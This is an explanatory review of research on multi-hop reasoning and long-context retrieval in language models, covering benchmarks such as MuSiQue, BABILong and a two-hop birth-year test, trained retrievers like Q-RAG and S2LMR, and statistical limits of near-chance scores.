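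On MuSiQue, changing the distance between the two documents within the same third of the context changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both documents to another third changed it by 8.3 points. Distance also mattered little when the documents were in different thirds. Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.1% with one document in the first third and one in the middle, and 29.1% with one in the first and one in the last. Position made less difference on NeoQA than on MuSiQue.

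The 2024 study *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* is one source of the distance claim, but its table fits the position account at least as well. With summaries in place of full documents, a version of Llama-2-7B scored 20.1% on HotpotQA when the supporting documents were first and second, and 10.3% when they were first and fifth. Distance hardly mattered when neither document was near the beginning. The model scored 4.7% with them fifth and sixth, and 4.2% with them fifth and tenth. Three of these four scores are below the 12.2% the model got with no documents, so this is weak evidence for either account.

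### The weakest link

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that when one supporting document is in a good position and the other in a bad one, accuracy moves towards the level of the worse position rather than the average of the two. They call this the weakest-link effect. The table gives results for two of their models on MuSiQue.

| Position of the two supporting documents | Qwen2.5-14B | Ministral-8B |
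|---|---|---|
| Both in the first third | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Both in the middle third | 28.2% | 18.7% |
| One in each | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Average of the first two rows | 31.9% | 24.2% |

In both columns, the mixed score is about halfway between the average and the score for the worse position, so the name somewhat overstates the effect. Some drop below the average is also expected if a model simply has to find both documents. If it found each one independently, with a probability that depends on its position, the mixed score would be the geometric mean of the first two rows, 31.7% for Qwen and 23.6% for Ministral. The measured scores are about two points lower, a small difference for a set of 1,246 questions.

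### Failing to find a fact and failing to combine facts

A wrong answer can mean that the model overlooked a supporting fact or that it found both facts but did not connect them. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by adding the hint "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" to the prompt. The hint should help if the model had been overlooking a document, but make little difference if it could not combine the two.

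The hint raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the documents were in the last third, and narrowed the differences in accuracy between positions. In one model, attention to the supporting documents rose, mainly in the deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that position lowers accuracy mostly because models fail to find the facts.

That conclusion is convincing for the effect of position, but it explains only some of the errors. The hint also makes the task easier by cutting 18 documents down to two, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they removed the other 16 documents, Llama-3.1-8B still answered only 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, against an average of 23.3% with all 18. The irrelevant documents lowered its accuracy by about 17 points, but most of its errors remained without them. Some of these errors were due to strict marking, but even with more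 lenient scoring, which would add 8 to 15 points, nearly half the answers would still be wrong.

Other researchers have tested for the same kind of error directly by asking the two sub-questions separately. Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B got both sub-questions right but the full question wrong in 25% of cases. When Meng and colleagues supplied only the two supporting documents, up to 18% of Gemma-3-27B's wrong answers to the full question came after it had answered both sub-questions correctly.

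*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within their advertised context windows. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question, so neither position nor distance can be the cause. Asking a model to repeat the evidence first reduced the loss, probably because the model could then work from a short text.

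Models that write out their reasoning seem much less affected by irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode scored at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two supporting ones, though it wrote about six times as much text as in its ordinary mode. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

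### From two hops to four in CRiT-QA

Each extra hop adds another fact to find and another chance to make a mistake. *CRiT-QA*, which includes one false chain per hop, takes MuSiQue questions and replaces the entities along each chain with invented ones. All ten models tested scored lowest at four hops on the same 100-point overlap measure as above.

| Model (release year) | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
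|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-13B-16k (2023) | 22.7 | 14.9 | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 35.6 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 44.8 | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 28.9 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 26.7 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 49.6 | 46.5 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 55.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 41.1 | 36.3 | 28.3 |
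| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 52.8 | 49.5 | 36.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best, with almost no loss from two hops to three. The other strong models lost most of their points on the fourth hop.

The false chains may add less difficulty than the design suggests. In a separate comparison scored by exact match, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 59.1% with the original supporting paragraphs, 50.9% once they contained invented entities, and 47.7% with the false chains added. Qwen2.5-7B got 35.0%, 24.8% and 19.3%. For both models, contradicting memorized facts lowered the score more than adding the false chains did. The 3-point effect of the false chains on Gemini 2.5 Pro is also uncertain, because the model's overall exact-match score is 44.3% in the main results and 47.7% in this comparison, a larger difference than the effect.

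Meng and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B only the supporting documents, in English, with no false chains. Its score still fell from 56.1 on two-hop questions to 48.8 on three-hop and 40.5 on four-hop questions. That loss of about 16 points is close to GPT-4o's on CRiT-QA. The two tests use different questions, and Meng and colleagues had only 182 with four hops, but the similar decline suggests that longer chains would lower CRiT-QA scores even without the false chains.

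## Can a model be trained to pass these tests?

Yes, networks of about 130 million parameters trained on these tasks answer BABILong questions at lengths where GPT-4 fails. Trained search programs also find the right facts in 10 million tokens of text. Some of this success depends on features of bAbI's stories that ordinary documents lack.

### Why ordinary retrieval misses the second fact

With retrieval, a language model doesn't have to read the whole text. A program splits the text into passages, and an embedder, a network that turns text into a vector, computes a vector for each passage and for the question. The program then gives the language model only the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

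Kuratov and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the five sentences whose vectors were closest to each QA1 question. Accuracy was about 60% whatever the length of the text, and retrieving twenty sentences did not help. QA1 needs only one fact, but "Where is Mary?" resembles every sentence about Mary. Only the latest one gives the answer, and the vectors contain no information about order.

With retrieval, Llama-3's accuracy on QA2 and QA3 fell below random guessing. Suppose a story contains "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway", and the question is "Where is the milk?" The search finds the first sentence because it mentions milk. The second doesn't mention milk, and the question doesn't name Mary, the bridge entity, so the second sentence ranks no higher than any other about someone walking through the house. Retrieval did better on QA4 and QA5, which need one supporting fact.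 On long inputs for those tasks, Llama-3 with retrieval matched or beat some of the weaker long-context models.

### Searching again with the facts already found

A program can find the hallway sentence by searching twice and adding the result of the first search, which names Mary, to the second query. The Memory Networks of 2014 worked this way on short stories. *Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to texts of up to 10 million tokens.

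Their program splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens and computes a vector for each chunk once. It scores every chunk against the question, picks one, and adds it to the question. It then computes a new vector for the combined text and searches again.

Sorokin and colleagues trained only the embedder, using reinforcement learning. The program receives a reward of 1 if it has collected all the supporting facts by the end of a search and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts each chunk's score to predict that final reward, so a chunk can get a high score because it makes the next fact easier to find.

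The program also needs to know where a chunk lies relative to the facts already found. Those facts divide the text into stretches. If *j* facts come before chunk *i*, the chunk receives the position

*ρ*(*i*) = 10*j* + 9 × (*i* − *b*ⱼ) / (*b*ⱼ₊₁ − *b*ⱼ)

where *b*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ₊₁ are the boundaries of its stretch. In a text of 100 chunks with one fact found at chunk 48, chunk 24 gets a position of 4.4 and chunk 74 gets 14.4. The size of the number shows whether a chunk comes before or after the known fact, and the numbers stay in the same range however long the text is.

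On QA3, Q-RAG scored 97.8 out of 100 for finding the supporting facts at 1K tokens and 96.5 at a million. The score penalizes both missing and unnecessary facts. The same search with an untrained embedder scored about 15, and a version trained on the marked supporting facts without reinforcement learning scored about 20. These results seemed to show that the task needed reinforcement learning.

### What supervised training was missing

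*S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) attributes the failure of the supervised version to three mismatches between its training and its use.

The largest concerns position. In one example, the question is "Where was the apple before the bathroom?" and the supporting facts are that John discarded the apple (chunk 48), went to the bathroom (chunk 31) and went to the office (chunk 27). The word "before" means the search should move towards the start of the text. An embedder given only the words of each chunk can't use this clue or distinguish John's trip to the office from his other trips.

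Hu and Ji trained such a position-blind embedder on QA3 and tested it on 200 questions. They supplied the correct earlier facts at each step so that one mistake could not cause another. The embedder ranked the right facts first at all three steps for only 8.5% of the questions. It failed at the first step about 67% of the time with ten chunks to choose from and about 66% of the time with 6,400, so text length was not the cause.

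The wrong answers used in training also differ from the ones an embedder must reject in use. The usual method trains an embedder to prefer the right passage to passages taken from other questions, which are easy to reject. In use, the wrong answers are other sentences from the same story. In all 128 examples that Hu and Ji checked, an embedder trained the usual way ranked at least one of these sentences above the correct first fact.

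The last mismatch is that some methods train later steps on the facts the program picked earlier, which may be wrong. Hu and Ji instead supply the correct earlier facts during training.

Their method, S²LMR, corrects all three. To measure the effect of each correction, they removed one at a time and counted how often the program found all three QA3 facts.

| Version | Found all three facts |
|---|---|
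| Full method | 99% |
| Later steps trained on the program's own picks | 95% |
| Wrong answers taken from other questions | 28% |
| No information about position | 11% |

In texts of up to 10 million tokens, S²LMR found all three facts more than 95% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model that read only the retrieved chunks answered more than 95% of QA1 to QA5 questions correctly at that length, about the same as with Q-RAG. In this comparison, the systems could search six times per question and got credit if the three facts were among the results. With exactly three searches, S²LMR peaked at 98.3% and Q-RAG at 87.6%.

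Training S²LMR for QA3 took 2.25 hours on one graphics card, compared with 54.4 hours for Hu and Ji's reproduction of Q-RAG. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Q-RAG performed best after about three hours, and Sorokin and colleagues report at most 12 hours per model on a different card.

Both methods get help that a general-purpose model does not. They train on marked supporting facts, as the first Memory Networks did, and S²LMR is also given, at test time, the number of facts each question needs. Neither kind of help seems essential on ordinary text. A version that learned when to stop searching found all the supporting paragraphs for 65% of MuSiQue questions, against 67% when given the number of facts. On HotpotQA, a version trained on supporting facts marked by another language model reached 88%, against 90% with facts marked by people.

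However, the method's advantage depends on the stories, where the order of the facts matters. Position information raised the QA3 score from 11% to 99%, but Hu and Ji switched it off for HotpotQA and MuSiQue because those questions draw on separate articles whose order doesn't matter. Beam Retriever, an older supervised method that reads each candidate passage together with the passages already chosen, did slightly better on both sets, scoring 94% on HotpotQA and 69% on MuSiQue. On QA3, it found all the facts only 20% to 30% of the time.

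### Reading the text in segments

Instead of searching, a model can read the entire text in pieces and keep notes. A recurrent memory Transformer cuts the input into segments of 512 tokens and reads them in order, passing 16 memory vectors from each segment to the next. For segment *X*ₜ and the memory *M*ₜ₋₁ left by the segment before it, the network computes an output and an updated memory:

*O*ₜ, *M*ₜ = RMT(*X*ₜ, *M*ₜ₋₁)

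Each segment takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text. But the memory has to hold everything the answer may depend on, and the question usually comes at the end, after nearly 20,000 segments in a text of 10 million tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues built their model on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 137 million parameters, and trained a separate copy for each task on 10,000 examples. They started with inputs of a single segment. When accuracy stopped improving, they moved to inputs of up to 2 segments, then 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32, which is about 16,000 tokens. At each stage they varied the length at random so that the model would not adapt to a single length.

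A network trained on QA1 barely changed its memory vectors while reading book text but changed them visibly when a fact appeared. The pattern was the same at 16K tokens and at 128K, eight times the longest training input. This explains how a network can handle texts far longer than any it trained on, since extra book text does little harm if it barely changes the memory.

A variant called ARMT still answered QA1 questions at 50 million tokens, about 3,000 times its training length. In the February 2024 paper, Kuratov and colleagues also tried a version that keeps every earlier set of memory vectors and searches them at each step. Less information then has to fit in the 16 vectors, but storage grows with the text.

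The 50-million-token result is for questions with one supporting fact. The averages over QA1 to QA5 in *Mastering Long-Context Multi-Task Reasoning With Transformers and Recurrent Memory* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev) look less impressive. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a dash where there is no score.

| System | Training on BABILong | 0K | 16K | 128K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
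| GPT-4 | None | 87 | 64 | 36 | – | – |
| Llama-3 (8B) with retrieval | None | 48 | 45 | 45 | 39 | 37 |
| Recurrent memory (137M) | One copy per task | 99 | 86 | 59 | 43 | 34 |
| Mamba (130M) | One copy per task | 98 | 99 | 93 | – | – |
| Recurrent memory (137M), question first and last | One model for ten tasks | 98 | 77 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | One model for several tasks | 94 | 82 | 10 | – | – |

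Guessing would average about 23%, assuming a one-in-six chance on four of the tasks and a one-in-two chance on QA4. The recurrent memory networks with a separate copy for each task scored far higher than GPT-4 up to 128K tokens, but by 10 million tokens they had lost most of their lead over guessing and scored slightly below Llama-3 with ordinary retrieval. Results at lengths beyond the training range also varied between training runs.

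QA3, whose stories contain up to 320 facts, was a particular weakness. Kuratov and colleagues found that Mamba, a linear model, did better on it than recurrent memory, but their implementation was too slow to test Mamba much beyond 128K tokens.

Allen-Zhu's linear models, described earlier, often lost a birth year after 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. A much smaller Mamba model trained on BABILong scored 93% at 128K tokens, so a fixed-size state is not in itself the obstacle. The tasks are not equally hard, though, because bAbI sentences are easier to pick out from old books than birth years are from an encyclopedia.

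Later designs aim for the same effect with less training on the test itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe CoMeT, a memory module that also reads text in chunks and can be added to an existing language model with little further training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) reports extending models trained on 4K-token inputs to 32 million tokens on RULER and BABILong by having them attend only to selected chunks.

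### Training larger models on one task

Further training also helps general-purpose models. After training on 1,000 QA1 examples, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B scored above 90% on QA1 at every length they could read, up to 16K and 32K tokens respectively. An earlier attempt with 100 examples improved GPT-3.5 at 16K, but its accuracy still fell as the text grew.

Kuratov and colleagues then tested the same two models on QA2 to QA5 without book text. GPT-3.5 had improved on those tasks too, but Mistral-7B had become worse. Training on one-hop questions can therefore damage a model's ability to chain facts, even when it scores near the maximum on the trained task.

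### Learning several tasks at once

A network trained separately for each task doesn't have to identify the type of question. Bulatov and colleagues removed this advantage by training one recurrent memory network on QA1 to QA10 together. They put the question at both the beginning and the end of the text so that the network could store only what it needed for the answer. Adding the question at the beginning raised average accuracy on inputs up to 32K tokens from 75% to 87%, while GPT-4 averaged 72%.

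The network no longer led GPT-4 at 64K tokens, where it scored 37% and GPT-4 scored 43%. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Bulatov and colleagues trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens, shows a similar limit. Training raised its score from 46% to 82% at 16K tokens, but only from 7% to 10% at 128K.

In a second experiment, Bulatov and colleagues tested whether a network that learns one task can do another. They used seven bAbI tasks whose answers are always one of the same six places, with short inputs of 512 tokens. A network trained only on QA1 scored 24% on QA2 and 0% on QA3. One trained only on QA2 scored 99% on QA2 and 3% on QA3.

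They then trained the network on six tasks and tested it on the one left out. It answered 99% of QA1 questions correctly, but only 68% of QA2 questions and 7% of QA3 questions. It scored 57% on QA4, where guessing gives 50%.

The QA3 score of 7% is below the 17% expected from guessing. The network had probably learned to give an object's current location, which is usually the wrong answer to a question about where the object was before. It had learned to chain two facts in QA2 questions but did not extend the method to QA3, which adds a third fact and asks a different question. bAbI's mixed questions exposed the same weakness in earlier systems.

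Raising the number of training tasks to ten improved accuracy on new tasks, QA11 to QA15, by about ten points. The network did better on these than any copy trained on a single task, but worse than larger models that had only seen examples in the prompt.

### Changed names and ordinary documents

The small networks' scores show that BABILong's tasks do not require a large model and that a limited memory can hold the necessary facts, but not that the networks could find and combine facts in other texts. bAbI's vocabulary is so small that a trained network may pick out the facts by words such as "Sandra", "football" and "hallway".

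Bulatov and colleagues tested trained networks by changing the names of people, objects and places. The networks trained on many tasks lost less accuracy than those trained on one. When the question came only at the end, the network trained on ten tasks lost almost no accuracy up to 32K tokens. When the question also came at the start, the same network did well on short inputs but quickly lost accuracy on longer ones, perhaps because it had to carry an unfamiliar question in its memory through every segment.

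The test is milder than it sounds. Bulatov and colleagues left the answer words unchanged wherever they appeared, to keep the possible answers the same. In QA1 to QA4 the answers are places, so a model could still use "hallway" and "kitchen" to recognize a sentence as a fact. Changing only the names also leaves phrases like "travelled to the", which are as good a marker as "Sandra".

It is also unclear which tasks the result covers. The paper's text lists QA1 to QA5, but the chart's caption lists QA11 to QA15, which the networks had not trained on and did much worse at. If the caption is right, the near-zero drop in accuracy means much less, because a network that already scores poorly has little accuracy to lose.

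Trained retrievers have been tested on a harder change, from one set of questions about Wikipedia to another. Sorokin and colleagues trained Q-RAG and Beam Retriever on HotpotQA, where Q-RAG found all the supporting passages for 89% of questions and Beam Retriever for 94%. On MuSiQue, the same retrievers did so for 55% and 36%. Q-RAG reached 72% when it was trained on MuSiQue itself. Part of Beam Retriever's lead on HotpotQA was therefore specific to that dataset.

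A model can also find the right passages and still answer incorrectly. On RULER at a million tokens, S²LMR scored between 99% and 100% on every needle task but 59% on multi-hop questions about ordinary text. On MuSiQue, 42% of the answers written from its retrieved passages exactly matched the expected answer.

*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) trains language models to gather evidence from long documents. The model keeps a list of passages and can add a passage, drop one, or explain how two fit together. The reward for each step is how much it raises the probability of the right answer, as measured by a separate model that stays fixed.

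Multi-hop questions complicate such a reward, because the first supporting fact may not help until the model has found the second. "Mary got the milk there" does not by itself make "hallway" a more likely answer. Gao and Marttinen therefore also credit each passage at the end, based on how much the value of the final list would drop without it.

Gao and Marttinen's training improved all three models they tried. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 43.7% to 48.8%, and each model scored three to four points higher than with the best alternative form of training. Gao and Marttinen did not test on BABILong, and they trained their models on questions from other collections, so their results are not directly comparable with those of networks trained on the same tasks they were tested on.

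## Why do small pretraining runs score near chance on two hops?

The networks in the previous section trained on thousands of examples of each task. A base model has trained only on general text, so its score shows what pretraining alone has taught it. Allen-Zhu tested base models in two studies to compare designs, such as Transformers and linear models, and needed tests on which a better design would score higher. On two-hop questions, almost every model he trained scored near chance, whatever its design.

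The earlier study used academic-scale pretraining, in which a model of about 1.3 billion parameters is trained on about 100 billion tokens (1.3B/100B). Papers often test new model designs at this size. Allen-Zhu trained Transformers and three families of linear models on the same text in the same order. He repeated each run with two or three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, and reported the best score on each test.

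### BABILong at academic scale

Allen-Zhu tried BABILong first, after rewriting the worked examples in its prompts. Most differences between models were too small to interpret, though linear models did worse than Transformers even on short inputs, and Transformers with a reduced position encoding did better with 4K tokens of book text. On QA2, the two-fact task, every model scored below 37% even without book text, which he describes as random guessing.

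In one example of a QA2 question, Charlie gets a bottle and moves to the balcony, and the model has to say where the bottle is. This makes the task look easier than it is. The story comes from the worked examples in the prompt that Kuratov and colleagues wrote, and it has only three sentences and one person. The test stories have up to 68 facts about several people.

Whether 37% counts as guessing depends on which answers the model is choosing from. QA2 has six possible answers, each correct for 14.6% to 18.7% of the questions. The table shows what several ways of answering would score. Its two trained networks are the ones Kaushik and Lipton tested on bAbI's task 2.

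| Way of answering | QA2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the six places at random | 16.7% |
| Always give the most common answer | 18.7% |
| Trained network with the right question and a random story | 17% |
| Pick at random among three places, one of them correct | 33.3% |
| Trained network with the right story and a random question | 86% |

A score of 37% is more than twice what uniform guessing among the six places gives. A model could reach it by guessing only if it first narrowed the six to fewer than three. Some very short stories mention only two or three places, but the average task 2 story has more than fifteen sentences and probably mentions most of the six.

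If a model guesses among six places whenever it can't solve a question, correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 37% into about 24% of questions solved. The best of these small models may therefore have answered up to a quarter of the QA2 questions properly. They may also have used a shortcut, since the 86% in the table shows that task 2 stories contain strong clues to the answer. But the network that scored 86% had trained on the task, and base models have had no such chance to learn its patterns.

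"Random guessing" is therefore too strong a description of the QA2 scores. They are still far below the 85% that BABILong counts as satisfactory.

### The two-hop birth-year test in full

BABILong was too hard to show differences between the small models, and needle-in-a-haystack tests were too easy, so Allen-Zhu wrote the birth-year questions. He calls the two-hop version 2-hop-L, where L is the number of tokens of background text.

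1. Make up six full names at random and draw three different years between 1950 and 2009.
2. Give three of the people one year each, in sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]."
3. Pair the other three people with the first three at random, in sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the same year as [Name]."
4. If L is above zero, scatter the six sentences through L tokens of Wikipedia text, keeping their order.
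5. Put a short instruction first. It explains that the text states some birth years directly and gives others only through a second person.
6. End with "Answer me: [Name] was born in the year of", using the first person introduced in step 3.

The model continues the last line greedily, always taking the most probable next token. It writes at most ten tokens, and the answer counts as correct if the right year appears among them. Allen-Zhu uses 1,000 questions at each value of L. Ten tokens can fit two years, which would give a guesser two chances, but scores close to 33.3% suggest that models rarely guessed twice.

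Because the pairing in step 3 is random, only a model that uses the same-year sentences can have a true accuracy above 33.3%.

To keep the test simple, Allen-Zhu did not shuffle the sentences, so the birth years always come before the same-year statements. This may not be the easiest order, because the input gives Ann's year before it mentions that Bob shares it, which puts the answer before the bridge. Meng and colleagues found that a larger model scored lower on HotpotQA questions when the document with the answer came before the one with the bridge entity. Putting the same-year statements first might therefore raise the scores somewhat.

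### What a range of 30% to 36% can show

With no background text, every model in the academic-scale study scored between 30% and 36%. The chance level is 33.3%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a pure guesser's score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(⅓ × ⅔ / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would score between 30.4% and 36.3%, within two standard errors of 33.3%. The best and worst of a dozen guessers would typically be five points apart, so the spread among the models is about what guessing would produce.

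Reporting only the score from the best learning rate also raises results slightly. The better of two runs that only guess averages about 34.2%, and the best of three about 34.6%. A score of 35% after such a selection is therefore no evidence of two-hop skill.

Models that score near chance may still be able to solve a few of the questions. A model that solved 4% of them and guessed on the rest would score 36% on average. Allowing for sampling error, a model that scored 36% could have a true accuracy of up to 39%, which would mean it solved about one question in twelve. The scores therefore show only that no model could do the task reliably.

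The scores also can't be used to rank the models. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A six-point gap would look meaningful between two models chosen in advance, but the best and worst of a dozen models that are only guessing often differ by nearly that much. Reliably detecting a true difference of two points would take roughly 8,700 questions per model.

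Even with that many questions, accuracy would not show how close a model is to learning the skill. The small network that Guo and colleagues trained guessed for hundreds of steps before its accuracy jumped to 100%. A network about to make such a jump can have the same score as one that never will.

### Sixty-four larger runs

Allen-Zhu's next study tested whether larger models would do better. He trained models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters in 64 runs, 16 with Transformers and 48 with linear models. Most runs used a trillion tokens, ten times as many as before, and four of the 1.3B runs used two trillion. He had released the results by December 2025 and finished writing the paper later.

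The training text was also better. It came from Nemotron-CC, a collection of web pages that Nvidia filtered for quality and partly rewrote with a language model. The text in the earlier study was only filtered.

Poor training is unlikely to explain the low scores on 2-hop-L, because these models were strong for their size. The plain 8B Transformer averaged about 62.6 on ten standard benchmarks, while a similar model that Nvidia trained on the same data for the same number of tokens averaged 60.1. A version with Canon layers averaged 63.6, slightly above the 63.2 of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about fifteen times as many tokens.

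With no background text, the 8B Transformers reached about 50%, and every other configuration stayed within five points of chance (33.3%). With 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, the 8B Transformers lost most of that advantage, although they still answered at least 99.5% of the one-hop questions. At longer lengths many configurations fell below 33.3%, perhaps because they had begun to give years other than the three stated.

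The 50% score is about eleven standard errors above chance, so sampling error can't explain it. Allen-Zhu concludes that no model "reliably beats random guessing", though he calls the 8B Transformers a partial exception. That conclusion is fair for questions with background text but too strong for the bare questions. A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest, or if it always ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two. Either way, the models must have made some use of the same-year sentences.

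The improvement at 8B may not be due to size alone. The 8B models also have more layers than the 3B models (32 against 26) and a different tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries against 32,000 for the smaller models. How a tokenizer splits names and years into tokens could affect how easily a model matches them. But the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B linear models used it too and stayed near chance.

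The evidence for the improvement comes from only four runs. The designs with and without Canon layers were each trained at two learning rates, and each design's score is the better of its two. Allen-Zhu did not repeat any 8B run with a new random seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting point, so it is unclear how much the 50% would vary between runs.

### What the failure is not due to

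The models could read the sentences and find a year in them, since they answered nearly every one-hop question correctly when there was no background text. Limited memory is also unlikely to be the cause, because the input is short and the Transformers below 8B stayed near chance on two hops even though they can look back at every token.

Changes to the prompt made little difference. Besides cities, colleges, reworded questions and worked examples, Allen-Zhu tried full birth dates, other answer formats and a prompt without the opening instruction. For the published results he kept the instruction and left out the worked examples, because a failure on a shorter prompt is harder to attribute to prompt length.

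He also trained hybrid models, which combine attention with linear layers. Some alternated the two, some ran them side by side, and some mixed them with learned gates, with different proportions of attention. None could reliably answer two-hop questions. He doesn't give their scores, so a hybrid could have scored 33% or reached 50%, like the 8B Transformers.

These checks suggest that most of the models had not learned to chain the two lookups during pretraining. Accuracy alone doesn't show which step failed.

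### BABILong averages for the larger models

The 64-run study also used BABILong, where scores were well above chance. Allen-Zhu averaged 20 scores, covering five tasks (QA1 to QA5) in four settings (the facts alone, and 1K, 2K and 4K tokens). The table gives these averages in per cent.

| Model size and training tokens | Plain Transformer | Transformer with Canon layers | Linear models, lowest to highest |
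|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 36.0 | 45.3 | 37.0 to 40.5 |
| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 34.1 | 43.7 | – |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 42.4 | 49.4 | 37.9 to 42.6 |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 51.3 | 55.3 | 39.2 to 44.8 |

Guessing would average about 23%. But these averages are a poor measure of two-hop skill, because only QA2 and QA3 need more than one supporting fact. A model that answered every QA1 and QA5 question correctly and guessed on the other three tasks would score about 17% on QA2 and QA3, and 50% on QA4, where a guesser chooses between two rooms. Its average would be 56.7%, higher than any score in the table.

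A model could therefore reach 55% without ever combining two facts. It could also be fairly good at QA2 but lose points on longer inputs. The average does not distinguish between these cases, and both are consistent with the results on 2-hop-L.

The table also shows how unstable such comparisons are. With 1.3B parameters and one trillion training tokens, the plain Transformer scored lower than every linear model, but with 8B parameters it outscored them all. Doubling the training tokens of the 1.3B Transformers lowered both of their scores by almost two points, though those runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates.

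Allen-Zhu calls BABILong noisy and for that reason discounts a 2.6-point drop in one 8B linear model, but he treats the 4- to 9.6-point gains from Canon layers as real. Those gains are better supported because they appeared in all four Transformer settings and in 19 of the 20 combinations of task and setting.

### Why equal scores do not show equal designs

Researchers compare designs by training one model of each and looking at their scores. Allen-Zhu's results show two ways in which one design can be better than another even when their scores are about the same.

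One reason is seed noise. In the academic-scale study, Allen-Zhu trained the same Transformer with eight random seeds. Its scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two tests of extracting information from documents, they varied by 8 and 9 points. The seed initially changed both the order of the training text and the model's starting point. When he later fixed the text order and varied only the starting point, the scores still varied substantially. In the conference version, Allen-Zhu estimates that scores differ by 1 to 2 points between designs and by 2 to 4 points or more between seeds.

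Averaging over several seeds would reduce the noise, but small differences would still take many runs to detect. If the best and worst of eight runs differ by 4 points, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.4 points. Detecting a one-point difference between two designs would then take about 16 runs of each.

Allen-Zhu estimates that training takes about 5,200 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip per billion parameters per trillion tokens. Training an 8B model on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 40,000 hours and costs roughly $100,000. At the same rate, an academic-scale run costs less than $2,000.

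Sixteen runs per design would cost about $28,000 at academic scale and about $1.6 million at 8B, assuming that large runs are as noisy as small ones, which Allen-Zhu did not measure. He used his runs to try different learning rates instead of repeating seeds. This shows whether a result appears again in a second run, but it mixes the effect of the learning rate with the noise. The 64 runs took about 1.2 million chip hours, or about $3 million.

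The other problem is a floor effect: the test is so hard that every model scores no better than guessing. Suppose one design would learn to chain two facts after two trillion tokens and another only after ten trillion. At one trillion, both would score 33%, the chance level. More seeds and more questions would measure that score more precisely but wouldn't reveal the difference between the designs.

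When Allen-Zhu trained small networks on Depo, an artificial multi-hop task, Transformers learned to follow two to four times as many links as linear models did. But when pretrained at academic scale, both kinds of model scored at chance on 2-hop-L.

A larger run can remove the noise problem for some skills. Canon layers had no clear effect at academic scale, but in the larger study, the Transformer with Canon layers had the higher average score on 13 standard benchmarks in all eight matched pairs. The larger study used different text as well as more tokens, so either change could have made the difference visible. The earlier result did not mean that the two designs were equally good.

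The larger runs still mostly scored near chance on two-hop questions. Even if a bigger model learns them, Allen-Zhu expects the same problem with three-hop questions, which would presumably need a still larger run. He also argues that comparisons of these models on any benchmark probably involve almost no two-hop reasoning.

The evidence does not fully support that last step. 2-hop-L tests whether a model can choose among three competing chains, but a benchmark question may contain only one. A model may also answer a two-hop question by recalling the answer from its training text or by elimination. Models could therefore answer such questions correctly without the skill that 2-hop-L measures, and their scores could differ between designs for other reasons.

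### Does this mean that the models cannot reason in two hops?

Allen-Zhu concluded from the academic-scale study that all the models "fail 2-hop reasoning". The study tested base models, mainly on one family of questions, and didn't let them write out steps, so the claim may be broader than the evidence.

Allen-Zhu deliberately chose base models, and argues that later training cannot easily supply a skill that is missing after pretraining. In his earlier experiments, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions could not learn to correct errors from brief further training. It needed about as much additional training as the original pretraining.

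In contrast, Guo and colleagues trained Llama2-7B for only 1,000 steps on two-hop prompts with one distracting chain, and it then performed well on prompts with several. The two results don't directly conflict, because Llama2-7B may already have been closer to having the skill than Allen-Zhu's models were, and its training prompts had the same form as the test prompts. Allen-Zhu has released the weights of his 16 Transformers, so other researchers can try the same training on them.

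He also tested his base models before any training devoted to reasoning, whereas some released base models have already had some. The Olmo team, for example, put reasoning traces into the last part of base-model training. A low score on 2-hop-L is therefore weak evidence about other base models of the same size, and even weaker evidence about finished assistants.

Guo and colleagues found similar guessing in public base models on subjects other than birth years, but those models usually completed a chain correctly when the prompt contained no distracting chains. These models are better described as lacking the ability to pick out the right chain from several, and 2-hop-L always includes several.

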